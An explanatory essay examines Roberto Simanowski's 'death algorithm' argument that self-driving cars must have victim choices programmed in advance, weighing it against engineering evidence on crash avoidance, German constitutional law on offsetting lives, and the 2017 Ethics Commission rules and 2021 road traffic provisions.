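# Roberto Simanowski on delegating life-and-death decisions to autonomous vehicles

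## Simanowski's argument that the choice must be programmed in advance

Roberto Simanowski uses the term "death algorithm" (in German, *Todesalgorithmus*) for the part of a self-driving car's software that determines whom the car endangers when every available manoeuvre is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Simanowski, born in 1963, is a German media and cultural theorist who held professorships in Providence, Hong Kong and Basel until 2018 and has since lived as a writer in Berlin and Rio de Janeiro. In 1999 he founded *Dichtung Digital*, a journal of digital aesthetics. His books of the 2010s moved from digital art to the politics of data and social media.

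Simanowski discusses the subject in three texts. His essay "The Death Algorithm" appeared in English in his collection *The Death Algorithm and Other Digital Dilemmas* (MIT Press, 2018). The Viennese publisher Passagen published his German book *Todesalgorithmus* in 2020. He returned to autonomous cars in *Narrative der Weltbeglückung*, an essay mainly about language models, in the June 2023 issue of the monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik*.

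For Simanowski's purposes, a self-driving car is one that needs nobody at the wheel. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, makes the same distinction in The Michigan Engineer's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses prescience and patience* (2025), saying that a car either needs a human driver or doesn't, and that the rest is nuance. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale, meaning they drive without human help within a limited area or set of conditions.

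Debate about autonomous vehicles draws heavily on the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments. In the basic case, a runaway tram is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In a companion case, the bystander can stop the tram only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Either action kills one person to save five. Yet most philosophers accept throwing the switch, as Roff (2018) reports in *The folly of trolleys*, while most laypeople think it wrong to push the man.

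Simanowski's version has a child on one side and a group of pensioners on the other. His argument runs as follows.

1. Driverless cars will have fewer accidents than human drivers. The on-board computer can use the driving experience of all the other computers, handles more information faster, never tires, never drinks and never texts. It would therefore be morally irresponsible not to introduce such cars.
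2. Some accidents will remain in which nobody can prevent a death and only the victim is open to choice.
3. A human driver reacts on the spot. Software cannot, so somebody must fix beforehand whether the car swerves to avoid the child or the pensioners.
4. Whichever way they fix it, they set human lives off against each other.
5. The law in Germany and many other countries forbids this.

Simanowski's opening claim about safety creates the dilemma, because a society could refuse driverless cars and keep its principles intact if they were merely convenient. His claims about accidents and software are empirical, while those about offsetting lives belong to ethics and law.

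Evidence since 2020 has supported Simanowski's forecast about safety. Waymo's comparison with human drivers in the same cities shows that its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 82 per cent fewer with any injury. The figures cover more than 170 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, according to Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*.

### Do accidents leave a choice of victims?

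The media scholar Tobias Matzner thinks trolley cases are a poor basis for thinking about real cars. *Autonome Trolleys und andere Probleme* (2019) criticises the whole debate rather than Simanowski in particular, but Matzner's central doubt, about control, applies directly here. For a trolley case to occur on the road, a car must recognise in time that it cannot avoid a crash and still be able to steer accurately towards one person and away from another. The quick reactions that make such a choice conceivable also make it rarer. Matzner cites simulations of real crashes in which faster emergency braking would have prevented up to half. In the remaining cases, the car may already be braking at full force by the time it becomes clear that braking will not be enough, and the shorter the distance, the less likely it is to swerve without skidding.

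The car would need a dedicated model to crash deliberately into a wall or a verge, and engineers would have to produce the training data for it at great expense. The model would itself be dangerous, because a false alarm could trigger it. Matzner doubts that controllable dilemmas would occur often enough to justify such a model.

Simanowski also traces the tram case to Philippa Foot, who introduced it in 1967 alongside the case of a judge who can prevent a deadly riot only by having an innocent man executed. Foot took it as settled that the driver should divert the tram and that the judge must not sacrifice the man, and she wanted to know why the two cases differ. So she did not treat the question people now put to car makers as open. She also excluded uncertainty to bring out the moral difference, but car makers cannot exclude it.

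A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 looks much like the accidents Matzner has in mind. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a child ran into the road from behind a tall SUV, and the robotaxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who got up and walked to the pavement. Waymo estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo describes only one response, hard braking, and mentions no second person whom the car might have hit instead.

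In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the engineer Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, objects to calling the collision unavoidable. According to the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), the crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Koopman argues that a careful driver slows down on such a street before any child is visible. Six days earlier, a robotaxi from Waymo's competitor Zoox had struck an opening car door, and Koopman similarly asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open.

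If Koopman is right, many "unavoidable" accidents are unavoidable only in their last second or two, which leaves fewer of the cases on which Simanowski relies. But this also supports his argument, because a manufacturer does decide in advance how fast every car in its fleet will pass a school. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) asks the prior question of why anyone accepts a choice between deaths instead of working for a future in which traffic kills nobody.

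Simanowski's premise holds even if such accidents are rare, since he needs only a few across a large fleet, and a manufacturer would have to answer for those too. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, an online experiment on whom a self-driving car should spare, goes further and says in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* that the problem also arises in regular driving. Matzner's doubt about control is a stronger objection than rarity, because if a car cannot control whom it hits, there is no choice to program.

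### Estimates, weights and learned driving

The bystander at the switch chooses once and knows what will happen. A car chooses continually, from incomplete sensor readings. Heather Roff, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, describes this with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. At each moment the surroundings are in some state *s*, which the car never observes in full. It works from a belief *b*, a probability for each state that might be the true one, and it updates *b* with every new observation. A policy assigns an action to each belief. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less:

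V(b₀) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with γ between 0 and 1

Engineers assign each outcome a number, *r*, which is high for a smooth trip and very low for a collision. The formula does not require a value for children or pensioners.

It does require numbers, though, and these raise further moral questions. In *Ethik & autonomes Fahren IV*, Knollmann (2019) builds on Roff and asks what a car should do if one course carries a 30 per cent chance of a severe injury and another a 70 per cent chance of a slight one. Someone has to decide how much worse the severe injury is. He concedes that such questions start to bring the trolley problem back.

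Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. They define risk as the expected severity of a collision, which differs between parties because a crash that dents a car may kill a cyclist. They simulated 683 traffic scenarios in which a car minimised its own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two. At one T-junction, the car turned left before another vehicle arrived when minimising its own risk, but stopped and let the vehicle pass under the other two settings. Across all scenarios, minimising the average raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent, compared with minimising only its own risk.

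These engineers used an average rather than a rule about whom to sacrifice, and it moved danger from some people to others at an ordinary junction where no crash was imminent. This is Rahwan's point in a form engineers can measure. It partly supports Simanowski, because somebody did decide beforehand whose risk counts and how much. But they did so by setting a weight that affects every turn and merge, which is very different from an instruction to spare the child.

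Cars in service are even further from following a list of instructions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains its driving model by reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties for what the model does in simulation. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company prefers to let data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. A separate onboard system checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and serves as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The post does not explain what happens when every available path risks a collision, the only case that interests Simanowski.

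Waymo's competitors increasingly rely on a single "end-to-end" system, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In a pure end-to-end system, one network turns raw camera images directly into steering commands. Waymo objects that this makes it hard to understand how the car reaches a decision. Finding a rule about victims in such a network would be even harder.

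Waymo (2026) judges how well its cars avoid crashes in emergencies against a computer model of a careful and competent human driver, who revises expectations as a situation develops and then brakes, swerves or does both. The company's description of the model is about avoiding collisions, and it also does not mention the age or number of the people at risk.

Even so, these cars distribute danger every day. Mogg (2026) reports in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* that hard braking has injured test drivers in both companies' vehicles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in Phoenix in which another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo that had braked and changed lanes after a dog entered the road. The seemingly neutral rule "just brake" puts some of the risk on the passengers and on whoever is following.

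Simanowski's book does not fit easily with the idea of a fixed instruction. In its first chapter he calls the death algorithm the younger brother of SpamAssassin, an early junk email filter, and traces self-driving cars back to the way such filters learned to sort wanted from unwanted mail, first under supervision and later without it. This describes learned behaviour, but a few lines later he says the car's makers equip it with a specific morality for emergencies.

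Even if a car can learn, however, people must still decide beforehand what it should learn to do. Roff is impatient with trolley problems, but her view on this point is close to Simanowski's. She writes that a car could learn how to act in a dilemma only by practising on hundreds or thousands of such cases, and that its engineers would first have to specify which outcome is right, which cannot be derived mathematically. Knollmann adds that no suitable data exist, because people do not agree on what a good decision in a dilemma would be.

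### Whether leaving the machine alone settles the matter too

In 2023 Simanowski restated his claim in a form that much better suits driving systems that learn from data. People do not really know how to align the AI in a car or a language model, that is, how to give it the right values, yet he argues in Blätter that they "cannot not align" it. If nobody does so deliberately, whatever is in the majority in the training data determines the result. He spells this out only for language models, but the point also applies to cars. A driving model trained on ordinary traffic will do something when braking is not enough, even if nobody considered that case.

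This is a good answer to engineers who think that learned driving removes the problem, but it does not show that the rules must be explicit. If a model that nobody has adjusted also produces an outcome, then cars can go into service without anyone having written down whom to endanger, and Waymo's apparently have. The argument supports the weaker claim that human choices about data, rewards and weights shape the result before the accident, and that no version of the car is neutral.

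The weaker claim still has some force, because manufacturers can find out how their cars behave. Waymo runs tens of billions of simulated miles and uses an automated critic to look for bad driving. A company with such tools could learn whether its cars tend to stay in lane or veer towards the pavement when no safe option is left. If it learns this and changes nothing, the tendency is hard to distinguish from a policy. Roff cites a related point from the philosopher Patrick Lin, that programmers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to get it right and bear more responsibility for a bad outcome.

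But this fallback position weakens Simanowski's charge of unlawful offsetting, which depends on the programming weighing lives against each other. A rule that spares the child rather than the pensioners plainly does this. It is much less clear that a default of braking in a straight line does, even if its victims are foreseeable.

In his 2023 essay, Simanowski also suggests that the real message of AI may be that people must settle things they never had to settle before, because automation requires standardisation. This seems right for cars, whether the choices are explicit or implicit. Human drivers panic in many different ways, whereas cars that run the same software react to a given situation in the same way, and somebody has approved that software.

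Matzner complains that the debate has reduced ethics to decisions that people make in advance and machines then carry out, as if a tragic accident were a task with a correct solution. This criticism applies only partly to Simanowski, since he holds that the accident has no right answer. But he shares the debate's habit of looking for morality in the decisions that drivers used to make. Matzner would rather examine who owns the roads and the data, and whether planners will build future streets for automated vehicles or for human drivers.

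### The car as a test drive

In the preface to *Todesalgorithmus*, Simanowski calls the death algorithm the test drive for a society in which AI takes the wheel. The book moves from the car to the climate crisis, which people may be unable to solve because they put themselves and the present ahead of others and the future. He asks whether a sufficiently strong AI, with a mandate from human beings, could govern them for their own good, as a worried nanny or a kindly dictator. He compares this to a return to paradise, before human beings could tell good from evil, where nobody has to decide and so nobody can decide wrongly. He writes that whether such a paradise would be desirable depends on what one takes the meaning of life to be, and he grants that neither technology nor politics is ready for it.

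The car is a rather weak test of all that. A society that lets software brake its cars has not handed over its climate policy, and the step from one to the other needs a separate argument. Simanowski might not mind this objection. He describes the book as speculation that is not tied to the current state of technology, takes his method from the "what if" scenarios of speculative design, and borrows from another philosopher an ideal of wandering thought in which being stimulating matters more than being consistent. That disclaimer is enough for the kindly dictator but less adequate for the car, because he states as fact that the decision must be programmed in advance, and the dilemma depends on it.

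Reviewers of the English collection responded more to its urgency and style than to its engineering. Manuel Portela, in *Ethicizing algorithms*, reads the death algorithm as a symptom of utilitarian thinking, in which people judge by total consequences and are ready to calculate the value of lives. He finds the tone often polemical and some of the evidence anecdotal, but he considers Simanowski always lucid and recommends the book to policy makers and engineers. Gilbey (2019), reviewing *The Death Algorithm and Other Digital Dilemmas* for Times Higher Education, credits it with a novel perspective and calls its language "aggressive and untamed". He also asks whether buyers would choose a car that they knew gave an unknown pedestrian a better chance of survival than their own family. The book reminded Gilbey, who writes science fiction, of Kurt Vonnegut.

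## Counting lives and the dignity of the person

Simanowski thinks that any programmed choice of victims, whatever rule it follows, weighs lives against one another and so endangers human dignity. Article 1 of the German constitution, the Basic Law, declares human dignity inviolable.

As the public lawyer Antje von Ungern-Sternberg explains in *Tod durch Algorithmus* (2019), German lawyers discuss the ban on offsetting lives mainly through two cases: a 2005 law on shooting down hijacked aircraft and a 1951 thought experiment about a railway. Both cases involve an older dispute about whether the number of lives at stake matters.

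### The case for counting and the Kantian objection

A utilitarian judges an action by its total consequences for everyone affected. If a car is bound to kill either five people or one, a utilitarian will therefore have it kill the one, other things being equal. The argument is that everyone's life is worth the same, so five deaths are a greater loss than one, and whoever lets the five die owes them an explanation of why one person should count for as much as all of them together. Most participants in the Moral Machine also preferred to save the larger group.

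Immanuel Kant held that a human being is an end in himself, whom others may never treat merely as a means. The force of this principle is clearest in a case that the criminal lawyer Liane Wörner borrows in *Der Weichensteller 4.0*. Five patients will die without a heart, lungs, kidneys or a liver, and a surgeon could save them all by killing one healthy person. The arithmetic is the same as on the road, yet hardly anyone would allow the killing. A utilitarian can answer that people would soon fear hospitals, but then the wrongness of the killing depends on whether the public learns of it.

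In this form, the objection does not apply to the car. The surgeon needs the healthy person's body, but a car that swerves onto the pavement to avoid five people would save them just as well if no pedestrian were there. The swerve conflicts with another idea of Kant's, that a thing with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, while a person has dignity, for which there is no equivalent. German constitutional lawyers have adopted both ideas. According to a common definition that von Ungern-Sternberg quotes, nobody may degrade a human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The ban on offsetting lives rests mostly on the idea that people are not replaceable. Subtracting one death from five and counting the difference as a gain of four lives treats people as interchangeable, even if nobody makes use of the one who dies.

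### The judgment on hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. After about half an hour it was clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he later landed without resisting arrest. With this and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. The air force first had to try to warn and divert the aircraft, and only the defence minister or the minister's deputy could give the order to shoot.

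Six people complained that the law let the state deliberately kill the victims of a crime. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the provision void because the federal government had no power to use military weapons in what the constitution treats as disaster relief, and because shooting down innocent passengers and crew violated the right to life in conjunction with human dignity.

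The court could have stopped after the first ground, as Oliver Lepsius points out in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*. But parliament could have fixed that defect by amending the constitution, whereas no amendment may limit the protection of human dignity. The appeal to dignity also ruled out any weighing of lives. A statute may limit the right to life if the limitation is proportionate, but the protection of dignity is absolute, so the number of people in the target area makes no difference.

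The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that people on a hijacked aircraft no longer have any control over their situation and that the hijackers already treat them as objects. If the state fires on the aircraft, the court argued, it too treats them as "mere objects in its rescue operation to protect others", even though they are also victims it ought to protect.

Defenders of the law replied that the passengers were doomed anyway, and that shooting down the aircraft would shorten their lives by a few minutes and save everyone on the ground. The court rejected this, because life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live. It added that the people giving the order would rarely know that the passengers were doomed. According to the pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit, interceptors can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft, and judgements about the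 hijackers' aims usually remain speculative to the end. The court also rejected the suggestion that passengers consent to such a death by boarding, calling it "an entirely preposterous fiction". It held that dignity did not rule out shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one with only attackers on board, since holding attackers to the consequences of their own choices treats them as responsible persons.

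The passage on doomed passengers helps Simanowski most. A pedestrian on the pavement has far more to lose than they did, since he is in no danger until the car turns towards him. If the state may not take a few minutes of life from the passengers to save a full stadium, it is hard to see how it could license a car to take decades from the pedestrian to save five people.

### A killing that the law excuses but does not allow

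The court expressly left open whether someone who gave or carried out such an order anyway would be guilty of a crime. It could do so because German criminal law separates whether an act was wrong from whether the person is to blame for it. A justification makes the act lawful, while an excuse leaves it unlawful but spares the person punishment.

In Hans Welzel's switchman case of 1951, a goods wagon breaks loose on a mountain line and races towards a stationary passenger train. At the last minute a railway official switches the points and sends it onto the only siding, where it kills three workmen, as he foresaw. Wörner explains that he has no legal justification. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code requires that the interest he protects substantially outweigh the one he harms, and German lawyers overwhelmingly hold that more lives do not outweigh fewer, even fifty against three. If he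 had left the points alone, he would have acted lawfully, however many people died on the train.

Section 35 excuses people who commit an unlawful act to save themselves or someone close to them, but the passengers are strangers to the switchman. Courts and scholars have therefore developed an unwritten excuse for people caught in a tragic situation with no way out, and Wörner treats the switchman's case as the model for it. Von Ungern-Sternberg reports that most lawyers would probably not excuse the switchman, because the workmen were in no danger until he acted. She also recalls that Welzel wanted the excuse in order to defend doctors who had taken part in the Nazi "euthanasia" programme and who said after the war that by selecting some patients they had saved many others. That history gives little support for turning the excuse into a general permission.

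A programmer cannot have this excuse, because it is a concession to a human being under extreme pressure, and somebody writing the rule at a desk months earlier is under none. The excuse also covers only what one person did in one emergency, while a line of code is an instruction for every emergency of that kind. The state can forgive an act afterwards even if it may not authorise it beforehand, but the programmer does everything beforehand. Simanowski is right to give the timing so much weight.

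The same difficulty arises with the people inside the car. A driver who runs down a pedestrian to escape an oncoming lorry may have an excuse under section 35, and some lawyers infer that a self-driving car may put its occupants first. Von Ungern-Sternberg disagrees because the occupant, like a train passenger, does not make the decision, so there is no decision under pressure to excuse.

So the programmer needs a rule that is lawful from the start, and Wörner thinks there is one. In her example, five youths run into the road, oncoming traffic blocks one side, and a mother and child are on the other. Wörner argues that the programmer must not make the car swerve, so it drives into the youths. She finds this unsatisfying but lawful. If she is right, Simanowski is wrong that every choice breaks the ban he invokes, at least on its orthodox reading.

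### Five on the road, one on the pavement

Suppose five people are on the road ahead of the car and one is on the pavement. The car cannot stop in time but can steer, and anyone it hits will die. The table compares a rule that minimises deaths, a rule to brake and stay in lane, and a lottery with equal chances.

| Rule | Expected deaths | Risk to each person on the road | Risk to the person on the pavement | Risk to someone equally likely to be any of the six |
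|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Brake and stay in lane | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Toss a fair coin | 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend has defended a random generator for such cases, as Wörner reports. The ban on killing forbids programming the car to kill either the five or the one. Weigend argues that a programmer cannot obey both prohibitions, so either choice is lawful and chance may decide. Wörner answers that the programmer can obey both by writing no instruction to kill anybody. Only saving the five requires a command to swerve, and swerving kills the person on the pavement.

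For von Ungern-Sternberg, drawing lots is an impartial way to distribute a risk of death, and she cites the lottery that selected American soldiers for Vietnam. (Critics found its results skewed, probably because the balls were poorly mixed.) A fair coin gives all six people the same chance of survival but leads to two more expected deaths than the minimising rule. Weighting the lottery to give the five a five-in-six chance of surviving cuts the expected deaths to 5/3, but the rule then depends on the number of people in each group.

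The last column of the table contains the best argument for swerving. *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016), by the philosophers Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, discusses a program that weighs potential victims against each other to minimise the number and severity of injuries. Von Ungern-Sternberg draws on their work to defend such a program without relying on utilitarianism. On this argument, a moral rule must take into account in advance the interests of everyone involved, and nobody knows where they will be standing when the accident happens. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people dies with probability 5/6 if the car stays on course and 1/6 if it swerves, so each has reason to accept the swerve beforehand. With *n* people ahead and *m* to the side, the two risks are *n*/(*n* + *m*) and *m*/(*n* + *m*), so swerving lowers everyone's risk whenever *n* is larger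 than *m*.

This reasoning does not involve adding one person's loss to another's. Each person compares two risks to his or her own life. When the programmer wrote the rule, it was also in the interest of whoever later dies under it on the pavement.

But the argument holds only if the chances are equal, which is why the German Ethics Commission of 2017 made it a condition that such programming reduce every road user's risk to the same degree. Let *q* be the probability that a particular person, if caught in such an accident, is the one on the pavement. Swerving kills him with probability *q*, and staying in lane kills him with probability 1 − *q*, so the swerve is in his interest only if *q* is below one half. For somebody who always walks, and walks alone, *q* might be 9/10. The rule that saves the greater number then raises his risk of death in these accidents from 1/10 to 9/10. It makes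 people who travel in company safer by putting him in more danger, and he has no reason to agree to it. Hevelke names higher risks for certain groups as one of the central problems of such a program.

Counting lives is harder to defend when outcomes are uncertain. In a more realistic case from von Ungern-Sternberg, swerving carries a 55 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian on the pavement, while staying in lane carries some smaller risk for each of three pedestrians on the road. If that smaller risk is a risk of death, a rule that minimises expected deaths makes the car swerve once the risk to each of the three exceeds about 18 per cent. Just above that threshold, the rule exposes one person to a 55 per cent chance of death to spare three others a risk of less than one in five each, which it would be odd to call saving three lives.

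Age and sex can also affect a car's choices indirectly, through predictions of harm. According to figures von Ungern-Sternberg cites, a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age with whom she collides, and a driver of 70 is three times as likely to die as one of 20. A car that uses such figures will often steer towards men and the young because they are more likely to survive. She holds that dignity forbids ranking people by age or sex, yet she accepts this result because the figures are used only to predict harm. A young man put at higher risk because he would probably survive may not find that distinction convincing.

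Even with equal chances, the argument justifies too much. It would also let surgeons kill one healthy person to save five patients, because adopting that rule before anyone knows who will fall ill cuts each person's risk of death from 5/6 to 1/6. The argument is even stronger for shooting down a hijacked aircraft. Suppose 100 people are on board and 900 are in the stadium it is about to hit. If nobody shoots, all 1,000 die. If the air force shoots, only the 100 on board die, so the risk for someone equally likely to be any of the 1,000 falls from certainty to one in ten. The passengers lose only minutes of life, yet the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law allowing such shootings. Anyone who defends the swerve must therefore point to something other than the reduction in risk that distinguishes the car from the hospital and the aircraft.

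### Whether a blind rule offsets lives at all

Offsetting lives means weighing them against each other and letting the result decide. A rule does this if changing only the number or ages of the people involved can change the car's course. Under the minimising rule, the car stays in its lane when one person is on the road and five are on the pavement, but swerves when the numbers are reversed. A car that always brakes in its lane, or always tosses a coin, decides the same way regardless of who is there or how many they are. Such a rule may be cruel, but it does not weigh lives against each other. This is the strongest objection to Simanowski's claim that any decision breaks the ban on offsetting lives.

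Staying in lane also has some merit of its own. Von Ungern-Sternberg compares it to rails, which confine a train to a path that everybody can see. People off the carriageway could rely on a self-driving car not to turn towards them. She considers this rule, the lottery and counting all constitutional, but none of them compulsory. Wörner rejects counting and insists on not swerving. Both leave the programmer at least one lawful choice.

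The best reply on Simanowski's behalf is that software can't do nothing in the way a switchman can. A switchman who leaves the points alone lets the wagon continue on its course. On a bend, a car needs a steering command to stay in its lane and leaves the road if the wheel is held straight, so somebody has to define what "doing nothing" means. Whoever defines it also knows roughly what the rule will do across a whole fleet. Some people on the road will die to keep people on the pavement safe, even if that means five deaths to save one person. Von Ungern-Sternberg herself writes that letting things run is a decision against those it harms. On this view, somebody still weighs lives, but does so earlier, when comparing the rules.

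This shows that a blind rule is a choice with foreseeable victims, but Simanowski needs to show more than that. A programmer can prefer staying in lane because pedestrians should be able to trust the pavement, without putting a value on anyone. The philosopher Vanessa Schäffner (2024), in *Unfallalgorithmen*, treats these accidents as a problem of distributing risk. She writes that people decide such dilemmas rather than solve them, and that they can do so without denying the force of the opposing reasons.

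If foreseeable victims were enough for a rule to count as "offsetting", the ban would also apply to every speed limit above walking pace, and the death algorithm would be no worse than the highway code. As von Ungern-Sternberg notes, society accepted the dangers of road traffic long ago for the sake of its benefits. Simanowski can avoid banning such speed limits by reserving "offsetting" for rules that count or rank people, but then the ban does not cover some programmed choices.

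The reply is harder to dismiss if a manufacturer simulates all three rules and chooses staying in lane because it kills the fewest people over a year. The manufacturer has then counted lives to choose a rule that itself ignores numbers. This breaks the ban only if the ban covers the reasons for a rule as well as its content. The aircraft judgment is little help here, because the law in that case openly authorised the killing.

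### From the aircraft to the car

The judgment concerned soldiers killing on a minister's orders, whereas a carmaker is a private company. Von Ungern-Sternberg also argues that a law on shooting down aircraft directly interferes with the right to life, while a crash rule that counts victims distributes the risks of traffic to protect as many lives as possible. Such a rule falls under the state's duty to protect life, where the legislature has discretion, as it does over the waiting list for donor organs. The comparison with organs is imperfect, because a patient who does not get a liver dies of the disease, while the pedestrian on the pavement dies because the car turned towards him.

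The fact that programmers do not know their victims is also a weak defence. Parliament did not know who the victims would be when it passed the Aviation Security Act, yet the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a general rule after a complaint by people who merely flew often. Wörner concludes that if the legislature could not authorise the sacrifice of innocent people in advance, a programmer cannot either.

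The carmaker's status as a private company also matters less than one might expect. Von Ungern-Sternberg holds that dignity binds private programmers too, so a manufacturer may not rank victims by age. And once the state prescribes a rule for these accidents, the state itself is acting. A statute that required cars to swerve onto the pavement whenever this saved lives would be much like section 14(3), except that the person it endangered would otherwise have been safe. A requirement to brake and stay in lane is much further from the aircraft case, at least on a straight road, because it does not redirect the danger to anyone new.

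## What German rules say about unavoidable accidents

When Germany legalised driverless cars in 2021, parliament did not decide whether a car should swerve to save more people or brake and stay in its lane. It did settle some related questions, mostly by following a commission that had spent nine months on them.

### The Ethics Commission of 2017

The federal transport ministry, then called the BMVI, appointed the Ethics Commission in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Its members included legal scholars, scientists and representatives of industry and the churches, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf led its working group on unavoidable harm. Di Fabio and the minister presented the final report on 20 June 2017, according to the engineering academy acatech's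 *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). The report, BMVI's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules, and rules 7, 8 and 9 deal with dangers that remain despite all precautions.

Rule 7 gives human life priority over every other interest the law protects. A car must therefore be programmed to accept damage to animals or property if this protects people.

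Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a decision between one human life and another. The Commission held that these decisions depend on the specific situation, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It added that a court may excuse a driver afterwards, but programmers cannot turn that judgment into a general instruction. Simanowski also thinks that such accidents have no right answer, but he infers that somebody must choose anyway. The Commission's test is very demanding, since few traffic rules are ethically unquestionable. A car also still needs software for the accidents that rule 8 describes.

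Rule 9 has four parts:

- Cars may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable".
- Those who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who do not.

The ban on offsetting victims is hard to reconcile with the allowance for reducing injuries. Suppose a manufacturer programs its cars to hit the smaller of two groups whenever they can't avoid hitting one. This is general programming that reduces the number of injuries, which is permitted, but it also sets victims against each other, which is prohibited.

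The Commission's explanation does not limit the permission to ordinary driving, such as the speed at which cars pass a school, and the prohibition to comparisons between people in an emergency, though that would be one way to reconcile them. The Commission cites the 2006 judgment on hijacked aircraft, under which the state may not sacrifice innocent people for others. It then argues that programmers do not know who the victims will be, and that minimising their number could be compatible with human dignity if it lowered everyone's risk equally. But it refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it calls the individual "sacrosanct". It also considers an exception for cases where several lives are already in immediate danger, and admits that its members disagreed.

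That exception could be very wide. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop but can still turn left or right, with people in all three directions. If everyone the car could hit counts as already in danger, the car may take the path with the fewest deaths, and the ban on offsetting has little effect.

The protection of people who did not create the risk limits the exception. It clearly bars a car from saving its passengers by hitting a pedestrian on the pavement, because the passengers take part in creating the danger and the pedestrian does not. The rule is harder to apply when five pedestrians are crossing the road and one is on the pavement, because the five are not driving either and it is unclear whether they count as taking part. Hilgendorf himself suspects that people can hold one life to weigh as much as any number of lives only while such decisions "remain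 textbook fictions".

### The Act of 2021

The Act on Autonomous Driving came into force in July 2021 and was the first comprehensive law of its kind in the world. It added provisions to the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, or StVG) that allow Level 4 vehicles to drive without a driver in approved areas. Section 1e(2) lists ten things that such a vehicle's equipment must be able to do. Under number 2, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (2003) with amendments up to 12 May 2026, the vehicle must obey traffic law and have an accident-avoidance system that meets these conditions:

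- (a) Its purpose is to avoid and reduce harm.
- (b) If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives the protection of human life the highest priority.
- (c) If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it provides for "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale", meaning no further weighting by personal characteristics.

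Clause (c) applies to danger (*Gefährdung*), not only to certain death, so it covers the usual case, in which a car can only estimate who might be hurt.

Lawmakers have since changed the surrounding provisions. The Bundestag passed its latest reform, the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), on 26 March 2026. By May 2026 the Act also accepted European type approval in place of a German operating permit, but clauses (a) to (c) still had the same wording as in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's November 2023 edition.

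Parliament adopted the priority of human life and the ban on distinguishing people by their features. It left out the sentence against offsetting victims, and it did not expressly tell manufacturers to save as many people as possible. The ban on offsetting, which Simanowski relies on, therefore does not appear in the accident provisions, and comes instead from the way most German lawyers read the constitution.

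The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance on approving and operating autonomous vehicles, added what lawyers call the "Mercedes rule". A Mercedes representative had announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Under the ordinance, if a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people, it must not rank those people's protection below that of the occupants, though it may treat both alike. The rule doesn't settle whether a car with four passengers may favor them over one cyclist because there are more of them.

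### Three accidents under the Act

If a car must hit either a dog or a child, clause (b) requires it to spare the child. The clause is less helpful when the danger to a person is small, as it may be for passengers when the car brakes hard for a dog. If human life had absolute priority, a car could never accept a tiny risk of someone's death to spare an animal. The clause doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so engineers have to choose a figure.

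If a car can't avoid hitting either a child or a pensioner, clause (c) forbids it to spare the child for being young or the pensioner for being old, but doesn't specify which of them it should hit. The manufacturer therefore needs a rule that ignores age, such as staying in lane or taking the path with the lower chance of a collision. The software may still expect a child to run into the road, because predicting someone's movement doesn't rank one person above another.

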